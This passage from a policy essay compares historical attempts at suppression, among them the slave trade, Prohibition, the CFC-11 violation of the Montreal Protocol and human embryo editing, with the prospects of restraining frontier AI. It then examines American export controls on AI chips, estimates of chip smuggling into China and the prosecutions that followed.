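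Suppression of the slave trade therefore depended mostly on coercion, but Britain kept paying for that coercion because of a norm against slavery. The core of the anti-slavery movement came from Protestant sects outside the Church of England, whose members believed God would punish the country for slavery and other evils. They were never a majority, but from the 1830s they could usually decide which party governed. Members of Parliament tried to withdraw the African patrols in 1850 and failed. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, in which ideology was the main factor explaining support for keeping the patrols.

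The campaign also contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more critical account, concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly.

### Alcohol prohibition

Demand for alcohol was equally persistent during American Prohibition, but the government was much less determined to suppress it. From January 1920 a constitutional amendment banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks, but drinking them remained legal and the law didn't punish ordinary buyers.

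Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists estimate consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, cases of alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness. They concluded that consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal in 1933 and took about another decade to recover fully. Angela Dills and Miron (2004) estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 percent. State bans and wartime restrictions had already cut drinking before 1920, so the federal law may have caused only part of the initial fall.

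Enforcement of Prohibition was thin from the start. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents for 106 million people, or one for every 70,000, and bootleggers could easily offer them bribes larger than their salaries. Congress expected the states to do much of the work, but Maryland never passed an enforcement law and New York repealed its own in 1923. Overloaded courts let many defendants plead guilty in return for a small fine, which a bootlegger could treat as a business expense. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from six months to five years, but by then the chance of serving such a sentence was too low for the change to deter many sellers.

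Supply was also very hard to stop. Anyone with sugar, fruit or grain could make alcohol at home, and smugglers brought it in from Canada and the Caribbean. Dealers diverted alcohol that the law exempted for medicine, religious services and industry.

The norm behind the law was strong among the rural Protestants who had campaigned for Prohibition and weak in the big cities, where many people saw the law as an attack on their way of life. When the Depression came, legal brewing promised jobs and tax revenue, and the coalition that had passed the amendment could no longer defend it. Drinking fell by about a third, which helped public health somewhat, but Prohibition failed as a ban because neither sanctions nor norms were strong enough to overcome demand, and most drinkers did not want a substitute.

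### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had good substitutes, which made a ban much easier. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam before scientists found that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFC production, and later amendments phased it out.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains how the Montreal Protocol made joining and complying worthwhile. The protocol bans trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contain them. Members never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would also have benefited members, by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Rich members also covered poorer members' compliance costs,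 and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Conditions were unusually favourable too. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the ban gave them a new market for the one they lost. Barrett still thinks the treaty's design made a huge difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

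#### The CFC-11 violation

Members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that emissions had risen, probably because someone was making CFC-11 again.

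Two networks had measured the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Researchers then used two stations in eastern Asia to follow polluted air back to where it came from, and traced much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021):

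| Emissions of CFC-11 | 2008–12 | 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

Much of the uncertainty in the global figures comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas stays in the atmosphere. An error in that estimate would shift every year's figure in the same way, so scientists know how the figures changed over time better than they know the level in any given year.

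Air samples could show roughly where the gas came from but not who was using it. Within months, *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, and executives described this as common practice in the foam industry. According to IIR's *Illegal production and use of CFC-11 in China*, some companies explained that the banned gas was cheaper and made better foam.

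The treaty's members discussed the problem at their next meeting. They had few formal ways to punish China, because the trade ban was aimed at non-members and China was a member. According to the World Bank, the protocol's procedure for violations focuses on helping countries return to compliance. The punishment came from China itself, which reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the science news service idw. EIA (2021) reported that China also announced six new testing laboratories and proposed higher fines, and that the country's plastics trade association urged companies to boycott illegal foaming agents.

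Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26 percent, give or take 9 points, between 2018 and 2019. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. They rule out the pandemic because emissions fell before it began. Production in eastern China seems to have started declining during 2017 and 2018, so some of the fall may have come before the public exposure.

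This violation is a rare example of cheating that was detected and acted on. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the report that revealed it. The delay was tolerable because the damage builds up gradually. If the later fall in emissions lasts, the extra gas will add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere. Stopping the violation was also relatively cheap, because the companies were saving money on an ingredient and could buy legal alternatives.

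The case also shows the value of a check that doesn't depend on the violator's cooperation. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, while the atmospheric data implied 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year worldwide. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in emissions, with a wide margin of error, but even with the air samples, nobody has identified all the other sources.

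Those gaps may be growing. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The protocol also lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks from this use, together with space debris, could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

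### Gene-edited babies and human cloning

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at chosen points. The edits were meant to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the following year.

*MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, but too late to prevent the births. Several foreign scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy, and none had made it public, although their profession overwhelmingly opposed such an experiment. A norm can therefore stop people from taking part without making them report someone who does.

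In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody was known to have repeated his experiment.

The sentence may have discouraged imitators, but it can't explain why almost nobody had tried before. CRISPR had been available since 2012, and many laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary skills. Most countries with a relevant policy already prohibited the procedure. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited it and none explicitly permitted it. Demand was also weak, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing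 embryos and choosing an unaffected one, which is safer than editing.

Companies are now testing this restraint. Two American companies founded in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, want to correct disease-causing genes in embryos, and Preventive has raised about $30 million. Both said they would start with laboratory research. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos, so a company that wanted to attempt a pregnancy would probably have to go abroad. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. If the method becomes safe and investors see a large market, the restraint may turn out to have delayed embryo editing rather than stopped it.

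Human cloning has a longer record of restraint. Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many governments soon banned the cloning of people. No claim of a cloned baby has been confirmed. The reward is small, because few people want a copy of themselves or a relative, and the risks are high. Chinese scientists transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to obtain two healthy infants, the first monkeys cloned by the same method, which they announced in 2018.

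Cloning spread where people objected less. Companies sell cloned dogs for around $50,000, and breeders clone horses and cattle. So norms and laws probably did matter for human cloning, but the incentive to clone humans was weak.

### Restraint without much punishment

The research group AI Impacts has studied three technologies that people held back from although the benefits seemed very large. It looked for cases of restraint, so its list can't show how common restraint is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of the value forgone:

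| Technology | Money | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | No estimate |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion a year | 1,000 to 10,000 a year |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 100,000 to 1 million |

#### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which a large country could easily afford. But most of the benefit would go to everyone else. A large country's own net gain would be about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global net gain. The gain to an oil company hoping to protect its market looks marginal, and a threatened coastal city could build flood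 defences for the same cost or less.

Scientists did much to restrain geoengineering by discouraging research. Before 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering and funding agencies tended to follow them. Campaigners also stopped some projects. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering*, an opinion piece in favour of the technology, mentions cancelled projects in Sweden and California.

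Governments say they know too little about the risks of geoengineering to go ahead, and opposition to experiments keeps them from learning more. The resulting delay may be ending. In 2025 a British government research agency committed funds to small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million. The temptation to use geoengineering will also grow as the planet warms. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the lack of deployment so far as unsurprising, since the damage from warming is not yet very high, and the lack of research as more striking.

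#### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power used the law to restrict it. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. With fewer plants to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so the restrictions slowed the technology as well as its use. Accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened the opposition.

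Norms differed greatly between neighbours. France went on relying on nuclear power while Italy gave it up. Substitutes made nuclear power much easier to give up, because a country that closed its reactors could burn coal or gas for electricity instead. The deaths from polluted air attracted less attention than a reactor accident would have.

#### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Such trials are legal, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. But nobody used one to test a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in conventional trials.

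Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life, or 720,000 for each month gained. The estimate assumes that manufacturers could have produced and delivered the doses that much earlier.

Ethics boards have to approve medical experiments, and their members have good reason to be cautious. People will blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will hold it responsible for the deaths caused by the delay if it refuses a trial and a vaccine arrives a month late. The boards also get no share of the profits from a vaccine, so larger potential profits don't make them more willing to approve a trial.

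The companies had less incentive than the public benefit suggests. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned much of the value of an earlier vaccine, because demand for doses wasn't changing that quickly. A company that defied the boards could also have lost its standing with doctors and regulators, and perhaps its business. Professional norms and the power to refuse approval were enough to hold back companies that had little to gain by resisting.

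## How far the historical cases apply to AI

The end of the Atlantic slave trade refutes the claim that nobody can ever suppress a highly rewarding activity. But one success provides little evidence about the chance of suppressing AI development. To estimate that chance, one would need to know how often attempts to suppress highly rewarding activities succeed and whether AI resembles the successes or the failures.

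### Which cases people count

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that counts of past technological restraint are probably too low, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces and some abandoned ideas may have left no public record. The abandoned ideas Maas found include radiological "death dust" weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

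Many of these cases are poor evidence that a government can suppress something people want. Cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft, and political infighting delayed India's bomb. Maas thinks that real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few of the cases. In one of the cases more relevant to deterrence, people in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, without any penalty, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

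Maas also mentions two delays to AI itself. Early attention and funding went to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and this may have delayed neural networks by decades. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". But AI earned little money at the time, and nobody was trying to suppress it.

The opposite bias affects lists like the one by AI Impacts, which set out to find cases of restraint. Suppose that governments have made 100 serious attempts to suppress something rewarding, and that 20 of them worked:

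| | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Public memory, if it misses three quarters of the successes | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| A list whose compiler looks for successes | 15 | 5 | 75% |

A list of successful attempts to stop a technology may include failures that nobody has discovered yet. In 1985 many people would have listed the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating. Nobody has a complete record of attempts either, so the true success rate is unknown. The cases are more useful for identifying which conditions help such attempts succeed than for estimating how often they do.

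### AI and the cases on six points

| | Historical cases | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Suppressing AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Small for users of CFCs, large for slave traders, survival for North Korea | Possibly decisive power, with large revenues along the way | Harder |
| Number of capable actors | Thousands of bootleggers, a few dozen possible nuclear states | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Easier for now |
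| Visibility of inputs | High for large enrichment plants, low for home brewing | High for large data centres, low for small ones | Mixed, and getting harder |
| Substitutes | Good for CFCs, poor for alcohol | Existing AI for many uses, nothing for military supremacy | Mixed |
| Whether one success is irreversible | Seldom | Possibly | Harder |
| Belief in the danger | Wide for ozone loss, divided for alcohol | Wide concern, no agreement on how large the danger is | Harder, but this could change |

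The possibility that building one superintelligence is irreversible matters most, because it changes what counts as a successful ban. Nine nuclear states instead of 20 is a good result for non-proliferation, and the ozone layer could survive several years of illegal CFC-11. If a single superintelligence could decide the future, a ban with either record would have failed. Human cloning and full-scale solar geoengineering are the clearest cases in the last two sections with no known violation, and in both, whoever went first would have gained fairly little.

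A slowdown has an easier standard to meet than a permanent ban, because it only has to delay development. North Korea eventually built a bomb, but it first froze its plutonium production for eight years, and its later cheating didn't undo that delay. History therefore supports a temporary limit on AI much better than a permanent one.

### Why AI may be harder to restrain

CFCs were used in a limited range of products, whereas AI chips can run a chatbot, help design a drug or train a more capable model. Limits on the chips would therefore affect businesses in most industries, and many of them would lobby against the limits.

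AI developers also earn money at every stage. A nuclear weapons programme produces nothing useful until it is nearly finished, so few customers lose anything if a government cancels it. A profitable trade can still be suppressed, as Britain showed with the slave trade, but that took 60 years and the world's most powerful navy.

Rapid algorithmic progress has no close parallel in the historical cases. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material should worry them. Nobody knows the minimum amount of computing for a dangerous AI system, and the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. A thief can also copy a stolen model, which is not possible with a stolen bomb.

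### Why AI may be easier to restrain

Anyone with sugar could make alcohol, but very few organisations can train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that few people keep dozens of advanced AI chips at home. Prohibition also tried to change the habits of millions of drinkers, whereas most people would hardly notice a ban on training more capable models. *Can a technology really be stopped?* notes that they could go on using the AI tools they already have.

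The same page lists industries that the United States already regulates heavily, including new drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing. It describes many of these rules as excessive, so they are decent evidence that a government can hold back its own industries despite the cost. They are weak evidence about rival states, because whether one country licenses its hairdressers does not affect another country's security.

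AI also differs from most of the cases in that it may kill whoever builds it, whereas slave traders profited from harm to other people and a nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies. According to If Anyone Builds It, people who say nobody can stop the race simply don't understand this danger to the builder. That may be true of some of them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in Tan's model players who fully understand the danger still race if they expect a rival to build anyway.

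### Export controls on AI chips

The most direct evidence about enforcement comes from American limits on selling AI chips to China. The United States introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

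#### How much gets through

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and counts chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's, so smuggling would have increased China's stock by roughly half.

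Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. One starts with publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to give a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells, and gives about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both draw on some of the same news reports.

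The first method assumes that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI based this assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the detection rates were 25 and 33 percent. Because the detection rate is assumed, the estimate can't be used as evidence of how much chip smuggling the authorities detect.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Like the air samples that exposed illegal CFC-11, these records can show that something is wrong without the violator's help, but they don't identify the violator.

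Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If smugglers face no other costs or penalties, the same calculation as for slave ships shows that smuggling is profitable until officials seize between a third and a half of shipments. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deliveries. But late detection doesn't recover the chips, so it deters smugglers only through the threat of prison and the loss of future business.

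#### Prosecutions and delay

The maximum penalty for a criminal violation of American export law is severe, at 20 years in prison. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions, which have produced some guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes another case, in which the owner of a small technology company allegedly used false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government.

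The largest prosecution concerns a scheme to divert servers made by the American company Super Micro. The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In March 2026 prosecutors charged a contractor, a sales manager and one of Super Micro's founders with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The contractor, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October. The founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the sales manager is still at large in Taiwan.

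Inspections did not prevent the diversion. Prosecutors allege that the 2,107 servers Super Micro's own compliance team counted in August 2025 were dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China. In December, just before a government inspection, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to help swap the serial-number stickers.

The charges came about 29 months into the scheme, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, almost four years after the scheme began. In Gan's main example, a country that broke an agreement needed only 12 months to catch up with its rival, so a response as slow as these prosecutions would come far too late. However, Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer long before the indictment became public. In a breakout, how soon someone cuts off the supply matters more than how soon a trial begins.

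The investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows the same difference. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024, then asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Nvidia's sales therefore stopped between five and 18 months after Commerce's investigation began, but the criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026.

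News reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Nvidia has not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled the rest, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. After two years of attention from the US government, it is still not publicly known where about 50,000 processors went.

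Enforcement also depends on a supplier that profits from sales. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked to meet a Commerce Department investigator in August 2025. House Democrats want to know whether the company interfered with the Megaspeed investigation. The bureau that enforces the controls says it follows the rules strictly, and Nvidia says it consults officials for guidance.

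#### Effects on Chinese developers

Despite the smuggling, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

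The controls probably explain much of this gap, but not all of it. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they might have bought fewer chips even in a free market. Evidence about what they could buy without the controls suggests that the controls still matter. Nvidia had 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a less powerful chip, Chinese companies could match the best American clusters at about 20 percent higher cost.

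The effect seems smaller on Chinese models than on chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, a sevenfold gap equals a lead of about 17 months, yet Parrack describes the American lead in research as a few months. Chinese developers can learn from published American work and rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, an eighth of the world's total, and finds that most of it comes from Chinese companies and remote cloud access.

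#### Changes of policy

Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, so some of the apparent failure of the controls came from what they allowed. American policy also changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
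| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lifts the restriction on the H20, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China during the roughly three months when the H20 chip was restricted. The restriction removed a legal substitute for smuggled chips, whereas the CFC ban worked because legal substitutes were available.

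The November rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts American buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its limit on remote access applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. It closes a gap four years after the first controls and is too recent to show results.

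### A limit on a rival and a limit on everyone

Export controls restrict one country for another country's benefit, so the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce them. Selling smuggled AI chips isn't illegal in China. Efforts to suppress the slave trade had the same weakness until Brazil and Cuba began to police their own ports. Each government would have a reason to search its own territory under an agreed limit, because its rival's restraint would depend on those searches.

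American export controls also let the supply of chips keep growing. The United States wants Nvidia to sell as many as possible to buyers the controls don't cover, and smugglers divert a small share of that trade. A treaty that halted production, or tracked every chip from the factory, would leave smugglers much less to divert. It could also cover Huawei's chips, which China has more reason to develop because of the controls.

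In other respects an agreed limit would be harder to enforce. The United States can keep its lead even if smugglers supply a third of China's computing power, but one hidden site might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence. Two percent of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would equal about 13,000 H100s, more than the 10,000 that could complete one of the year's large training runs in under ten months. The violator might also be a government, which could guard the site with soldiers, refuse entry to inspectors and imprison anyone who talked. Prosecutors took more than two years to charge the Super Micro defendants, who had none of these powers and used dummy servers and a hair dryer.
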